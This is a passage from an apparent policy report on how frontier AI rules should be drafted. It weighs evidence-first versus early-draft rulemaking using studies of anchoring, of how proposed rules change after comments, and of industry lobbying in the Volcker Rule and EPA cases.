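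Biased evidence is also a reason to publish early, since outsiders could point out what a government's findings had missed. The argument for making a rule first therefore depends on the narrower claim that companies hold the missing evidence and will keep it private unless the law requires otherwise. Casper and colleagues support this claim with lawyers' advice to businesses. Warnings that engineers put in writing can help the other side in a lawsuit, so companies have a reason to leave them unrecorded. If the law imposes the same duty on every developer, a careful company no longer takes on a legal risk that a careless rival avoids.

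They separate two kinds of rule. A substantive rule limits what developers may do with their systems, as a ban on an ingredient does for food. A process rule governs how developers work, as a duty to print nutrition facts does. Weak evidence can justify postponing a substantive rule, in their view, but it is a reason to pass a process rule. They list 15 goals of the second kind:

- Governments set up institutes to study risks, test systems and collect good practice.
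- Developers register frontier models with the government, including models they never release, and document each model's purpose, scale and computing power.
- Developers assess the risks and pay for an independent assessment as well. They also document how they will reduce those risks, monitor models after release, protect them from theft and shut them down.
- Authorities receive the full documents and the public receives redacted ones. Courts may compare a defendant's documents with those of other developers.
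- Developers report serious incidents promptly, the law protects and rewards whistleblowers, and AI-generated content carries a label.

Casper and colleagues call these goals "risk-agnostic", meaning that a government can adopt them without first deciding which danger is worst. This is true of registration but less true of risk assessments, because someone has to choose which risks the developer looks for.

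They also answer the warning about thresholds. They agree that computing power and cost are poor guides to danger, and that a government would need something better if it wanted to ban certain models. But for registration, they argue, the worst result is that some companies fill in forms unnecessarily, a harm they consider "practically negligible". They don't estimate that harm, and an independent assessment costs far more than a form. They respond that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have already promised risk assessments and staged releases, but those promises are little guide to the burden on a smaller company that crosses the same threshold.

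Casper and colleagues compared seven jurisdictions against the list. The table adds up their ratings.

| Jurisdiction, February 2025 | Goals met | Partly met or only proposed | Not met |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | 9 | 5 | 1 |
| China | 3 | 7 | 5 |
| South Korea | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| Brazil | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| Canada | 1 | 4 | 10 |
| United States | 1 | 2 | 12 |
| United Kingdom | 1 | 0 | 14 |

Canada, the United States and the United Kingdom met one goal, having an institute. Only the EU required developers to monitor models after release and report on them, and no jurisdiction's courts could compare developers' documents as the researchers propose. Brazil's score looks generous, since it depends on a bill that only the Senate had passed. The ratings record whether a rule exists, not whether anyone learned much from it. Giving every goal equal weight also understates the contribution of the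 British institute, which tests models without statutory backing. The comparison predates California's 2025 disclosure law.

A disclosure rule still has to get through rulemaking. In 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that developers report on their models and computing power, under an executive order from President Biden. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and Casper and colleagues feared that the proposal would stall permanently. The department had moved first with the kind of rule Casper and colleagues recommend, but it ran out of time before the administration changed, as Kovacs would have predicted.

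### What tobacco and fossil fuels can show

Casper and colleagues print three statements urging caution and invite readers to guess which concerned AI. A cancer doctor made one to Congress in 1965, about smoking. Another comes from a 1990 paper by Fred Singer against action on climate change, and the third from a 2024 letter in which Representative Zoe Lofgren and colleagues opposed the AI bill SB 1047. The three sound alike, but a sincere request for better evidence sounds the same as a dishonest one, so readers can't infer a speaker's motives from the resemblance.

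Tobacco companies' influence on regulatory procedure is better evidence. *Working the System*, an analysis of internal company documents, found that British American Tobacco began in the mid-1990s to consider lobbying in Europe for "structured risk assessment", which it saw as a way to prevent restrictions on smoking in public. Its managers had learned the method from Philip Morris. Britain and the EU later adopted reforms, known as Better Regulation, that require officials to gather evidence and consult before acting. Ulucanlar, Fooks and colleagues (2014) write in *Representation and Misrepresentation of Scientific Evidence in Contemporary Tobacco Regulation* that some places adopted such reforms under pressure from companies, including British American Tobacco, that expected the procedures to make health policies harder to pass.

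When Britain consulted in 2012 on plain cigarette packets, tobacco companies argued that the change would hurt shops and increase smuggling. *‘It will harm business and increase illicit trade’* describes leaked Philip Morris International documents showing that the company planned to spread such claims widely among officials and the public.

These cases show companies demanding evidence in bad faith, but they don't show that a regulator slows itself down by publishing what it knows. The EU took more than five years to revise its tobacco directive and adopted the revision in April 2014. *The revision of the 2014 European tobacco products directive* dates the Commission's proposal to December 2012, so most of that time passed before there was a published draft. The dates don't show how much of the time went to evidence and how much to lobbying or ordinary negotiation.

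One detail of the tobacco case even favours early publication, because the official finding threatened Philip Morris before any smoking ban followed from it. The company had campaigned to redefine risk assessment so that companies could use it to attack the classification of second-hand smoke as a human carcinogen. The lesson for an AI regulator is to keep companies from writing the standard of proof, and to set a date after which it will draft with whatever evidence it has.

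Those who make the comparison with AI admit that it has limits. Bommasani and colleagues say they aren't suggesting that AI developers share the motives of oil and tobacco companies, and point out that many AI developers have published safety frameworks and called for transparency. Hiscott concedes that leading figures in AI warn about their own products, though she adds the cynical explanation that they may want regulators to depend on them.

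In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) examined whether companies dominate the evidence in public comments. They collected 2,664 substantial comments on 40 AI-related federal notices and identified the sources each comment cited. Among comments of the same length, those from businesses cited less evidence overall, while those from universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and law. They found little support for the idea that comments alone let industry control what regulators know. However, they left out reports attached as supplements, and citation counts don't cover private meetings or companies' unpublished test results. The finding is therefore some reassurance about written comments on an evidence report, but not about what companies leave out.

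### Defending an evidentiary threshold

Some of the people Casper and colleagues criticise would reject even a disclosure rule. Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, wrote in 2024 that governments should depart from existing regulation only once they understand the marginal risks of AI. Read literally, that would rule out a new duty to report the information needed to understand those risks.

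The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a more careful objection. They argue that nobody can put a meaningful probability on the danger from human-level AI, because no past data exist to check the estimate, and that governments shouldn't act on such guesses. This is a good argument against using a forecast to justify banning a model. But a government doesn't need a forecast to justify registering models, only some reason to think the information is worth the burden of collecting it.

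*A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, a 2024 article by 17 researchers, applies the threshold only to "highly committal" policy. That is close to the view of Casper and colleagues, who nonetheless called the article's milestones unworkably vague and complained that five of the 17 hadn't disclosed industry positions. Disclosure would have been better, but the positions don't settle the argument. Two of the five, Fei-Fei Li and Percy Liang, later worked on the California report, which favours requiring companies to publish information about their systems.

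That report also gives the best reply to the idea that a threshold means waiting for a disaster. It counts modelling, adversarial tests and historical comparison as evidence, and notes that nobody has to watch a nuclear weapon explode to know it would do great harm. It also addresses what Yoshua Bengio's international panel calls the "evidence dilemma", in which early measures may prove useless but late ones may come after a sudden jump in capability has made the danger impossible to contain. The report's response is to propose rules that generate evidence.

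American law doesn't require proof of harm for every rule either. The bar association's lawyers quote a 2005 decision in which the D.C. Circuit accepted that an agency may sometimes rely on "informed conjecture".

A writer for Transformer, a newsletter on AI policy, suggested keeping the threshold and legislating before anyone reaches it. Under an "if-then commitment", a developer agrees to have particular safeguards in place if a model can do a certain dangerous thing, such as replace an expert adviser on biological weapons. Until then, the company only has to make a plan and run the tests. The writer wanted the law to require such commitments now, because a legislature that started only after a model crossed the threshold might need another 24 months. But the writer thought it was too early to write specific triggers into law. The commitments depend on tests that can detect the dangerous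 ability, and the writer conceded that those tests need a lot of work.

### Where the positions part

Advocates of publishing evidence, of drafting early and of starting with disclosure disagree on four questions.

| Question | Evidence first | Draft early | Disclosure rule first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does a draft fix the outcome? | Largely, because officials defend what they have written | No, because comments and courts force changes | It matters less for a reporting duty than for a ban |
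| Who gains from early participation? | Outsiders who lack a regular contact at the agency | Mainly parties with lawyers to spare | Few people, until companies have to share what they know |
| Can a regulator keep evidence apart from policy? | Well enough to publish findings without a remedy | It has little need to, since people can judge both together | Only in part, because getting the evidence takes a policy |
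| Is there time? | Yes, and early criticism saves work later | Often not, because every stage adds months | For restrictions, perhaps; for disclosure, no |

Past rulemakings can show how much agencies change a draft after comments and how long an early notice takes. They are a poorer guide to participation and to separating evidence from policy, because in many of them the agency could collect its own data or ask an industry with many members. A frontier AI regulator mostly can't do either.

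The two sides agree on more than the table implies. The academics who argued in 2025 for publishing evidence first also wanted compulsory disclosure. So do Casper and colleagues, and the California report leans the same way. The lawyers who oppose a compulsory early stage still want the agency to publish its studies by the day it proposes a rule. Casado is the clearest exception among the people quoted here. For everyone else, much of the dispute is over whether a regulator writing a disclosure rule should first ask what developers ought to report or publish a list and let them object.

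## Whether a published draft fixes the outcome

Much of the case for publishing evidence early depends on the belief that a published draft settles most of the argument. This could be true for three separate reasons.

Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to a starting figure or text, even with no stake in it, so it would affect commenters as much as officials. Commitment affects only the officials who announced the draft and have defended it since, so it should weaken when a different team or a new administration takes over. The legal pressure to stay close to the draft comes from the logical outgrowth test, which applies to American agencies but not to British departments.

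A regulator can counter anchoring by publishing two or three versions of a rule. It can counter commitment by giving the comments to staff who did not write the draft, and it can reduce the legal pull toward the draft by describing more possibilities in its notice. Publishing evidence first might help with all three, but only if officials haven't already written a draft in private and grown attached to it.

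### Anchoring in the laboratory

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published the best-known experiment in 1974. They rigged a wheel of fortune to stop at either 10 or 65, spun it, and asked people whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African was higher or lower than that number. Then they asked for an exact estimate. The median estimate was 25% among people who saw 10 and 45% among those who saw 65, although everyone could tell that the wheel had nothing to do with Africa.

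*Testing for Reviewer Anchoring in Peer Review* (2023) gives one explanation for anchoring, which is that people save effort by starting from whatever value they have and adjusting it too little. *The Minimum Wage as an Anchor* (2022) adds some support for this, since the effect grows when people are drunk or have a lot to remember. Anchoring has also replicated well. The Many Labs project (2014), which repeated a set of classic psychology experiments with 36 groups of participants, found strong anchoring in all four of its estimation questions.

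Negotiation resembles rulemaking more closely than guessing about the United Nations does. Dan Orr and Chris Guthrie's 2006 meta-analysis of simulated negotiations found a correlation of about 0.5 between the opening offer and the final deal. The correlation was weaker, but still present, when the negotiators were experienced or well informed. A new AI regulator would be neither experienced nor well informed. But rulemaking is very different from two people haggling over a price, because it lasts months and involves hundreds of people who can all read one another's arguments.

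Official figures can act as anchors too. In the minimum wage study, people who read about a particular minimum wage moved their idea of a fair wage towards it. When the figure was absurdly high, at $50 or $100 an hour, some people followed it and others ignored it. The numbers in a draft AI rule, such as a computing threshold or a reporting deadline, will probably anchor commenters more than the rest of the text, because few commenters will have a firm view of the right figure.

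The peer review study gives some reason to doubt that a flawed first version has a lasting effect. Some of the 108 researchers scored a paper with a serious flaw, then saw a corrected version and could revise their scores. The others saw only the corrected paper. The first group's revised scores were no lower than the second group's scores, so the first impression apparently did not last. This may not apply to officials revising a published rule, however, because they have a reputation to protect, while the researchers were judging someone else's work in private.

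There seems to be no published experiment comparing people who start from a draft law or policy with people who start without one, though a specialist journal may contain one that this report missed. Applying anchoring research to rulemaking is therefore an extrapolation, and a larger one for a rule's structure than for its numbers.

### How the law holds an agency to its draft

The logical outgrowth test exists because people who could not have foreseen a final rule never had a fair chance to comment on it.

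In 1979 the Department of Agriculture proposed changes to WIC, a programme that supplies food to low-income mothers and young children. The notice discussed sugar in cereal and juice, but the draft rule still allowed flavoured milk, as the programme always had. The department removed flavoured milk after 78 commenters asked it to. Chocolate makers sued, having seen nothing in the proposal to object to. In *Chocolate Manufacturers Association v. Block* (1985), the Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that the notice had been inadequate and that the department had to take comments on the change.

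In 1974 the Labor Department proposed to extend wage protections to home-care workers employed by outside companies, but in 1975 it decided not to. The Supreme Court upheld that reversal in *Long Island Care at Home v. Coke* (2007) because the department had only proposed the change, so the public could foresee that it might not go ahead.

An agency can usually scale back its draft, but it takes a legal risk if it extends the rule to something the notice never mentioned. If an AI regulator proposed requiring incident reports for publicly released models, it could easily narrow that duty after receiving comments. It would have more trouble extending the duty to models that companies use only internally, unless it had asked about them in the notice. Asking takes little effort, so a careful drafter can avoid much of the problem.

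The law professor Richard Pierce thinks the effect on agencies is severe. In *The Administrative Conference and Empirical Research* (2015), he writes that any significant difference between the proposal and the final rule raises the risk of losing in court, so agencies try to resolve every major issue before they propose. He quotes researchers who found that a rule "must be essentially in final form at the proposed rule stage". Studies of rulemaking found that agencies spend about twice as long working on a rule before proposing it as they do afterward.

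According to Pierce, the duty to disclose evidence adds a second pressure. The longer an agency waits after proposing a rule, the more likely it is that a new study will appear that the agency wants to rely on, and it may then have to publish another notice. This could be a constant problem for AI, where important test results appear every month. An early evidence report would not solve this, because the newest results would still arrive after the draft.

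Pierce says that agencies aim to publish a proposal that is "virtually identical" to the final rule. If they usually succeed, the two texts should match closely, and anyone can check whether they do.

### What happens to real drafts

Final rules often differ from their published drafts. In *Only One-Third of Proposed Regulatory Obligations Survive to the Final Rule* (2026), Andrew Leahey compared 954 proposed rules from 2016 to 2026 with their final versions. His program finds each sentence that orders, forbids or permits something, such as "the operator MUST inspect the equipment". It splits the sentence into the actor, the verb of command, the action and the object, and looks for a counterpart in the final rule.

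About 32% of the proposed obligations survived. The final rules dropped roughly 13,700, modified about 2,050, and added about 6,700 with no counterpart in the proposal. Only about 0.6% of the surviving obligations changed in force, for instance from "must" to "may". Leahey, who teaches law at Drexel University, concludes that the comment process works more like a filter than line-by-line editing.

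The program matches sentences by structure, not by meaning. If an agency rewrites "the operator must inspect the equipment monthly" as "monthly inspections of equipment are mandatory", the program could count one lost obligation and perhaps one new one, although nothing has changed for the operator. Leahey acknowledges this but points out that courts sometimes give weight to small differences in wording.

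It is also unclear whether the 32% includes the 2,050 modified obligations. Leahey describes the 32% in one place as having "survived unchanged" and in another as surviving in recognisable form. He also says the remainder were removed or rewritten beyond recognition, which suggests that the modified obligations are included. If they are, only about 22% of proposed obligations survived unchanged; if not, about 41% survived in some form. Both calculations assume that the 32% is a share of all the obligations together and not an average across rules.

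FRTracker's *Regulatory Requirements*, a page on Leahey's data source, explains that rules which incorporate duties from outside documents yield no obligations in the data. The program would therefore miss nearly all of an AI rule that told developers to follow a separate testing standard, however much the standard changed. The comparison also leaves out every proposal that never became a rule, and an agency that finalised a proposal in two instalments might look as if it had abandoned half of it.

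Two other recent studies count individual obligations and borrow from Leahey's method. *DOCKET* (Spangher, Peale and colleagues, 2026) used language models to extract and match provisions from 44 agencies. *Who Gets Heeded?* (Fan and Yao, 2026) covered 29 EPA rulemakings, mostly high-profile ones, and scored how similar each proposed obligation was to its closest match in the final rule.

| Study | Rules compared | How it matches obligations | Unchanged | Changed | Gone |
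|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leahey | 954 pairs, 2016–2026 | Sentence structure | 22% or 32% | 10% or 9% | 68% or 59% |
| Spangher and colleagues | 6,954 rulemakings, 2016–2026 | Language models compare provisions | 49% | 8% | 43% |
| Fan and Yao | 29 EPA rulemakings, 2010–2022 | Numerical similarity score | 48% | 50% | 2% |

The share of obligations that disappeared ranges from 2% to about two-thirds, but this range reflects the studies' methods more than the agencies' behavior. Fan and Yao's program counts fairly loose matches as modified versions of the original obligations, so it classifies almost nothing as removed. Leahey's program is stricter and counts many of the same kinds of rewriting as removal. The results are closer for the share of obligations left unchanged, which was half or less in all three studies.

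The larger dataset also casts doubt on Leahey's filter. He counted about 7,000 fewer obligations in final rules than in the proposals. Spangher and colleagues found that agencies dropped 70,279 provisions and added 71,857, so the final rules had slightly more provisions overall. The two totals are close, which suggests that agencies reworded many of the "dropped" provisions rather than removing them.

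Small edits can also change what a rule requires, for example by moving a deadline from 30 days to 15. Fan and Yao checked 150 pairs by hand to see whether the final version would require a company to behave differently. When the program had labelled a change as a mere edit, each researcher agreed with the label no more than about a fifth of the time.

Pierce's claim that draft and final rules are nearly identical therefore doesn't hold for American rules in general, though it may hold for some agencies. The number of new obligations suggests that the logical outgrowth test leaves plenty of room for additions, or that opponents seldom sue over them.

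Agencies differed widely in Leahey's data. Treasury kept about 57% of its proposed obligations, and Interior about 19%. Leahey does not claim to know why, but he suggests that some agencies may draft and revise more before they propose. An agency could therefore keep most of its proposal because it prepared carefully or because it refused to listen. An AI regulator's draft would also change little after publication if the regulator had privately settled the text with the three or four largest developers.

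### Which requests agencies accept

The kind of change an agency will accept matters more than how much the text changes. Stuart Shapiro's *When Will They Listen?* (2013) examined 12 rules with large economic effects, including the refrigerator standard and the cigarette warnings described earlier. The rules drew an average of 1,126 comments each. Shapiro's assistants used the agencies' published replies to record 708 issues that commenters had raised and whether the agency agreed.

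| What the commenter wanted | Share of requests the agency accepted |
|---|---|
| Clearer wording | 54% |
| Less regulation | 41% |
| More regulation | 35% |

Agencies agreed with 38% of requests for substantive changes, counting requests for more and less regulation together. The difference in agreement rates between requests for clarification and requests for substantive changes was statistically significant, but the difference between requests for more and less regulation was not. It made no difference whether one person or many people raised an issue. Agencies accepted only 14% of objections to their legal authority. Shapiro thinks this is partly because an agency that agreed would withdraw its proposal, so the rule would not be in his sample.

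Officials committed to their draft would produce this pattern by repairing unclear sentences and defending the policy. Agencies that judged each request on its merits would produce it too, because a complaint that a sentence is confusing is usually right and easy to fix. Counting issues also gives a disputed definition the same weight as a rule's central requirement.

Tran and colleagues describe a more recent study by Love, which covered 854 rules from 2017 to 2023. About two-thirds of the time when agencies cited a comment, they made no accompanying change to the binding text. That fits reasonably well with Shapiro's figure for substantive requests, though the two researchers counted different things.

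Agencies sometimes take the wording of a rule from public comments. Spangher and colleagues looked at comments that matched a provision the agency later changed or added. For changed provisions, the agency adopted a commenter's wording directly in about 11% of cases and paraphrased it in another 12%. For new provisions, the shares were 26% and 32%. A language model classified the cases, and human reviewers confirmed 80% of the direct borrowings they checked. This is fairly good evidence that a final rule can include ideas that were not in the draft.

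Many revisions have causes other than public comments. Commenters in Fan and Yao's study addressed fewer than 6% of the proposed obligations, and most of the revisions were to obligations that no commenter had mentioned. EPA revised 69% of the obligations that five or more people addressed, against 51.5% of the rest, but when obligations within the same rulemaking were compared, the difference could have been due to chance. Fan and Yao suggest that White House review, staff changing their minds, deadlines and the threat of lawsuits may explain many of the other revisions. They probably missed some of the comments' influence, because more than half of the comments sent to EPA were attachments and they could read only a sample of those.

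Shatilov's master's thesis, *From Proposal to Policy* (2024), found a closer link between comments and revisions. Larger revisions were associated with comments that focused more on the parts that later changed. But this doesn't show that the comments caused the changes, because commenters and officials may notice the same weak passages.

An agency's evidence can also change after it publishes a draft. *Public Comments' Influence on Science Use in U.S. Rulemaking* (Desmarais, Hird and Costa, 2019) traces how the research cited in EPA's impact analysis for one major rule changed after public comment. Comments from members of Congress and industry groups had the strongest effect, so the pressure to revise evidence may come from people with a stake in the outcome.

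### Options that never reached the page

These studies should reassure people who favour drafting early. Half or more of a published draft's obligations change or disappear within a year or two, and agencies add thousands of duties that were not in their proposals. So a regulator that publishes an imperfect draft is not stuck with its wording.

This reassurance is limited, because comparing a draft with a final rule shows only what happened to ideas that appeared in at least one of them. Suppose a draft covers AI models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. Commenters argue about the amount, the regulator doubles it, and the comparison records a substantive change. Perhaps the regulator should have covered companies instead of models, or required reports from the data centres that run the models. If nobody raised those ideas because everyone was focused on the threshold,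 a program that compares the two texts will not detect them.

Heavy deletion from a draft also does not necessarily show that consultation changed the regulator's plans. Shapiro raises the possibility that agencies "overpropose", asking for more than they want so that they look responsive when they give some of it up. If a regulator wanted ten duties, proposed 25 and cut 15, only 40% of the proposed duties would survive, but it would have got what it wanted. Shapiro does not measure how often agencies do this.

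Officials told Carrigan and Shapiro in interviews that comments on a proposal rarely contain an approach the agency hasn't considered. This could mean that agencies consider nearly everything, or equally that a draft leads people to comment on its contents rather than suggest alternatives. The interviews don't show which explanation is right.

Spangher and colleagues provide indirect evidence of how people respond to a draft. They had language models and humans comment on the same proposals, and sorted what each asked for. Of the human requests, 43.8% were for modifications and 30.4% opposed the proposal. For GPT-5 mini, an older and smaller OpenAI model, the figures were 85.9% and 5.1%. Evidently, not all human commenters accept a draft as the starting point.

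The model mostly did, though that may reflect training in politeness more than anchoring. If many people wrote their comments with similar tools, a draft could influence the debate more than it does now. Newer models may behave differently.

### An experiment that could tell

Separating these explanations would require comparing people who saw a draft with people who did not. An AI regulator could do this with a rule it was preparing. It would recruit a few hundred likely commenters, such as engineers, company lawyers, academics and campaigners, and give them all the same evidence report. One group would receive nothing else, a second would also receive a draft rule with a low computing threshold, and a third would receive the same draft with a high threshold. Everyone would then write down what they thought the rule should contain.

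If the people who saw the low threshold recommended lower figures than those who saw the high one, the draft was anchoring them. If the people with no draft suggested kinds of rule that hardly anyone in the other groups mentioned, the draft was narrowing the options people considered. Readers who didn't know each person's group would need to judge the quality of those suggestions, because a long list of bad ideas wouldn't justify delaying the draft. By a standard rule of thumb, detecting a shift of 0.3 standard deviations would take about 180 people per group, or 540 in all.

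Commitment affects officials, not commenters, so it needs a different test. Small teams of officials would write a mock rule, defend it publicly, and then revise it in response to a set of comments. Other teams would revise the same rule in response to the same comments, without having written or defended it. If the teams that wrote the rule changed it less, their commitment was holding them back. The organisers would tell half the teams in each group that a court would apply the logical outgrowth test, to show how much the law adds to the effect of commitment. They would need dozens of teams for a reliable result, and a mock rule could not reproduce the pressure of a real one.

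Existing records allow a cheaper but rougher test. When one administration proposes a rule and the next one finishes it, the new officials inherit the text and the legal test but never defended the draft themselves. Spangher and colleagues' data cover parts of four presidential administrations, so researchers could compare these inherited drafts with ones that a single administration proposed and finished. They would have to leave out rules on which the two parties disagree, since a new president often wants to undo those whatever the draft contains.

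## Who takes part before a draft exists

Comparing a draft rule with the final one doesn't show who shaped the draft. American law lets the public see little of the drafting period. After an agency proposes a rule, courts expect it to put the material it receives into a public docket, and many departments restrict ex parte contacts, which are private conversations about the rule between officials and interested parties. Before the proposal, officials can mostly meet whomever they like and keep no record. A few researchers have still counted who got in touch by telephoning commenters, reading old dockets and using meeting logs that some agencies chose to publish.

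### Private conversations about transport rules

People who answer an advance notice go on record before a draft exists, so researchers can list them by name. Naughton, Schmid and colleagues (2009), in *Understanding commenter influence during agency rule development*, used such lists to study 36 Department of Transportation rules and almost 500 comments. They found that early commenters affected what the department later proposed and helped stop rules they didn't want.

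In *The Politics of Ex Parte Lobbying* (2012), Susan Webb Yackee, one of the four researchers, later examined what commenters had done besides submitting comments. She studied 19 rules from seven transport agencies, on subjects such as school bus safety and bridge inspections. Her team sampled 230 of the 619 comments on the advance notices and interviewed 133 of the commenters by telephone. She left out 17 older rules from the same project, so the 19 are almost certainly part of the earlier 36, and the two studies shouldn't count as separate confirmations.

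Of the 126 people who answered, 49 said they had communicated with department officials outside their written comment, and more than two-thirds of those had met officials face to face. Government employees, most of them from state transport departments, made up 39% of the 49. Businesses made up 31%, and the other 31% ranged from unions and professional associations to private citizens. The government employees thought they had the most influence, and the businesses thought they had the least.

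Yackee then checked whether commenters got what they wanted. Students compared each advance notice with the proposal that followed, or with the notice withdrawing the idea, and scored whether the agency had moved towards more regulation or less. They scored each comment in the same way and counted a match when the two agreed. Among the 133 people, they found 91 matches, 68 in which the commenter wanted less regulation and got less, and 23 in which the commenter wanted more and got more. Yackee estimated that the chance of a match was 82% for someone with a private contact and 58% for someone without one, after allowing for whether Congress had ordered the advance notice and whether the White House had reviewed the proposal.

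A match is weaker evidence than it sounds, because it records only the general direction of the whole rule. Suppose ten trucking firms ask an agency to drop a requirement, and it does so because its own lawyers doubt its authority. All ten firms count as matches, even one that wrote only two lines. People who arranged meetings may also have had better arguments, or may have known which way the agency was leaning. They were recalling events from years before, and the question Yackee quotes did not ask when the conversation took place. Still, a gap of 24 points is large, and it persisted after she controlled for age, education, other lobbying tactics and the complexity of the rule. The conversations probably affected some of these rules, but the matches don't show which ones.

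Only 13 of the 19 rules reached a proposal, and 12 became final. Private contact seemed to help people more when an agency withdrew a rule than when it finished one, but the sample had seven withdrawn rules, so Yackee considers this only suggestive. An agency that asks questions early can drop the subject without showing the public a draft, which suits anyone who wants no rule. The subject would be harder to drop after an evidence report, because the findings would stay public even if no rule followed.

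### Letters and meetings on the Volcker Rule

The Volcker Rule comes closer to the sequence that advocates of early evidence want. The rule was part of the Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed in July 2010 after the financial crisis. It barred banks from trading for their own profit and limited their stakes in hedge funds and private equity funds. The Act left five agencies to define most of the important terms, but first gave the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a new panel of regulators, six months to study the subject and recommend how to proceed. The Council asked the public for views before writing its study, and four of the agencies proposed a rule in October 2011. Krawiec, in *Don't "Screw Joe the Plummer"* (2013), counted who took part in the 15 months between the Act's passage and the proposal.

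The Council received about 8,000 letters in 30 days on a technical question, before any draft existed. Three campaign groups had prompted most of them by circulating a form letter. The Council recognised about 6,550 as copies and described the other 1,450 or so as individual views. Krawiec and her assistants read those and found another 766 copies whose senders had cut the text or added a sentence about their own hardship. In all, 7,316 letters, or 91%, were nearly identical.

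Only 515 letters from private citizens were their own work. They averaged 86 words, and one was just the word "regulate". The writers were furious with the banks but did not help the Council decide what should count as banned trading. Letters from financial trade associations averaged about 4,000 words of legal argument and data, and the longest ran to 19,500. On the other side, public interest groups, unions and research bodies sent 14 letters that averaged almost 3,500 words. These groups could evidently write a serious submission, but there were far fewer of them.

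The difference was much greater in meetings. The Treasury, the Federal Reserve and three other regulators had begun to publish logs of their meetings about the Act, though no law required them to. Krawiec counted every organisation that attended a meeting where the Volcker Rule came up.

| Who attended | Attendances, July 2010 to October 2011 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Banks and other financial firms | 351 | 78.0% |
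| Law firms representing them | 35 | 7.8% |
| Financial trade associations, lobbyists and policy advisers | 33 | 7.3% |
| Public interest, labour, research and advocacy groups | 19 | 4.2% |
| The rule's two Senate sponsors, Paul Volcker, and their staff | 12 | 2.7% |

The financial industry accounted for 93% of attendances. J.P. Morgan Chase alone had 27, compared with 31 for everyone in the last two rows combined. These figures overstate the number of meetings, because a group meeting counts once for each organisation in the room. A single session between a trade association and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) in April 2011 included 27 financial firms. On the other side, four unions likewise attended one SEC meeting in October 2010. Counting each meeting once would change the ratio, but probably not enough to balance it. Industry also had better access to senior people. The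 chief executive of Goldman Sachs was the only outsider at a meeting with the SEC's chairman and two of her top officials.

If companies disagree with one another, regulators can hear both sides of an argument without public interest groups. Krawiec thought hedge funds might support a strict rule because they competed with banks' trading desks. Instead, the funds asked for a narrow one because they wanted banks to keep investing in them. Large investors such as pension funds, whom the rule was meant to protect from conflicts of interest, mostly did not take part.

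Krawiec did not measure whether the meetings changed the proposal. Her totals combine the months before and after the Council's study, so they can't show whether publishing it made access more equal. They do show that an agency can run an open call for views, publish a study and still spend most of its meetings with the companies it regulates.

*Meetings, Comments, and the Distributive Politics of Rulemaking* (Libgober, 2020) tries to estimate what such meetings were worth, using share prices in the minutes and hours after the Federal Reserve announced rules under the same Act. When the Fed published a proposal, firms that had met with it beforehand gained tens of billions of dollars more in total than the market would have predicted. They also did better than the most similar competitors that had not met with the Fed, though by a smaller margin. When the final rule came out, firms that had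 sent written comments did no better than similar firms.

Libgober suggests that meetings reach senior officials while most of their choices are still open, and comments arrive after those choices are made. He is rightly cautious about whether meetings cause firms to gain, since firms that already stand to gain from a likely rule have more reason to ask for a meeting. In his opening example, the Fed had to define "debit card network", and its definition left out PayPal and American Express, which spared them rules that bound Visa and Mastercard. A definition of which AI models a rule covers would likewise bind some developers and spare others, and each would want to discuss it with officials before anyone else saw it.

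### When companies know more than the regulator

Banks had to explain their businesses to officials who knew the field well. In pollution control, the agency may be unable to write a rule without the companies' help. The Clean Air Act requires EPA to base its limits on toxic air pollutants on what the cleanest plants in each industry already achieve, so the agency has to get that information from the plants.

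Wagner, Barnes and Peters, in *Rulemaking in the Shade* (2011), used EPA's dockets to trace 90 EPA rules issued between 1994 and 2009. EPA recorded an average of 178 contacts with outsiders per rule before proposing it. Industry accounted for about 170 of them, state regulators for nine, and public interest groups for 0.7.

About half of industry's contacts were written replies to EPA's requests for information. These are a normal part of collecting data, and calling them lobbying would be misleading. The other 84 per rule were less formal calls, letters and meetings. In an interview the researchers quote, one EPA official defended working closely with companies, saying that otherwise the agency would write ridiculous rules because "we don't fully understand what the hell we are regulating."

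The imbalance narrowed once EPA published a draft. Industry then sent an average of 35 comments per rule and public interest groups sent 2.4, and 48% of the rules received a comment from at least one public interest group. Groups with few staff seem to save their effort until there is a text to criticise, which is a reason to draft early. But EPA did not publish its findings for comment before proposing these rules, so we can't tell from the dockets whether an evidence report would have brought these groups in sooner.

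Of the significant changes EPA made after the comments, 83% weakened the rule. This is the least reliable figure in the study, because the researchers had to infer who wanted each change from its direction, and the students who classified the changes often disagreed, especially about the few that favoured public interest groups. The counts of contacts are more reliable because they took much less judgement.

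EPA's rules on testing chemicals are a closer parallel to AI, because their purpose was to produce evidence. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act, EPA could order a manufacturer to test whether a chemical was toxic. Wagner, West and colleagues studied 38 of these rules, nearly all from the 1980s and early 1990s, in *Deliberative Rulemaking* (2021). Companies knew far more about their own products than EPA's toxicologists did, and agency scientists consulted them constantly. In the three cases the researchers examined closely, EPA either relied on industry to write the proposal or exchanged drafts with companies before publishing a proposal. A federal court in New York approved such negotiations in 1984, provided that EPA then published the result for comment.

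Companies and their trade associations sent 89% of the comments, and public interest groups took no part at any stage in 31 of the 38 rules. The rules cost industry little and got no press coverage. But EPA rejected most of what industry asked for in its comments, even when nobody had argued the other way. EPA may have been acting independently, or it may have already settled the important points with the companies.

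A rule requiring frontier AI developers to test their models would share several of these features. It would apply to a few companies, involve technical choices about which tests to use, and cover products that the companies understand better than the regulator does. It would probably attract more attention than a rule about an obscure solvent, and more independent researchers can test a released AI model than can run a toxicity study. But the regulator would depend on the companies for information about what happens before release about as much as EPA did.

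### The case for the FCC's open questions

Wagner, West and colleagues compared the chemical rules with workplace standards from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) and broadcasting rules from the FCC, 125 rules in all.

| | EPA chemical tests | OSHA workplace standards | FCC broadcasting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules studied | 38 | 39 | 48 |
| When most recorded contact took place | Before the proposal | During the comment period | After the comment period |
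| Industry's share of comments | 89% | 66% | 67% |
| Average number of issues raised per rule | 13 | 45 | 8 |

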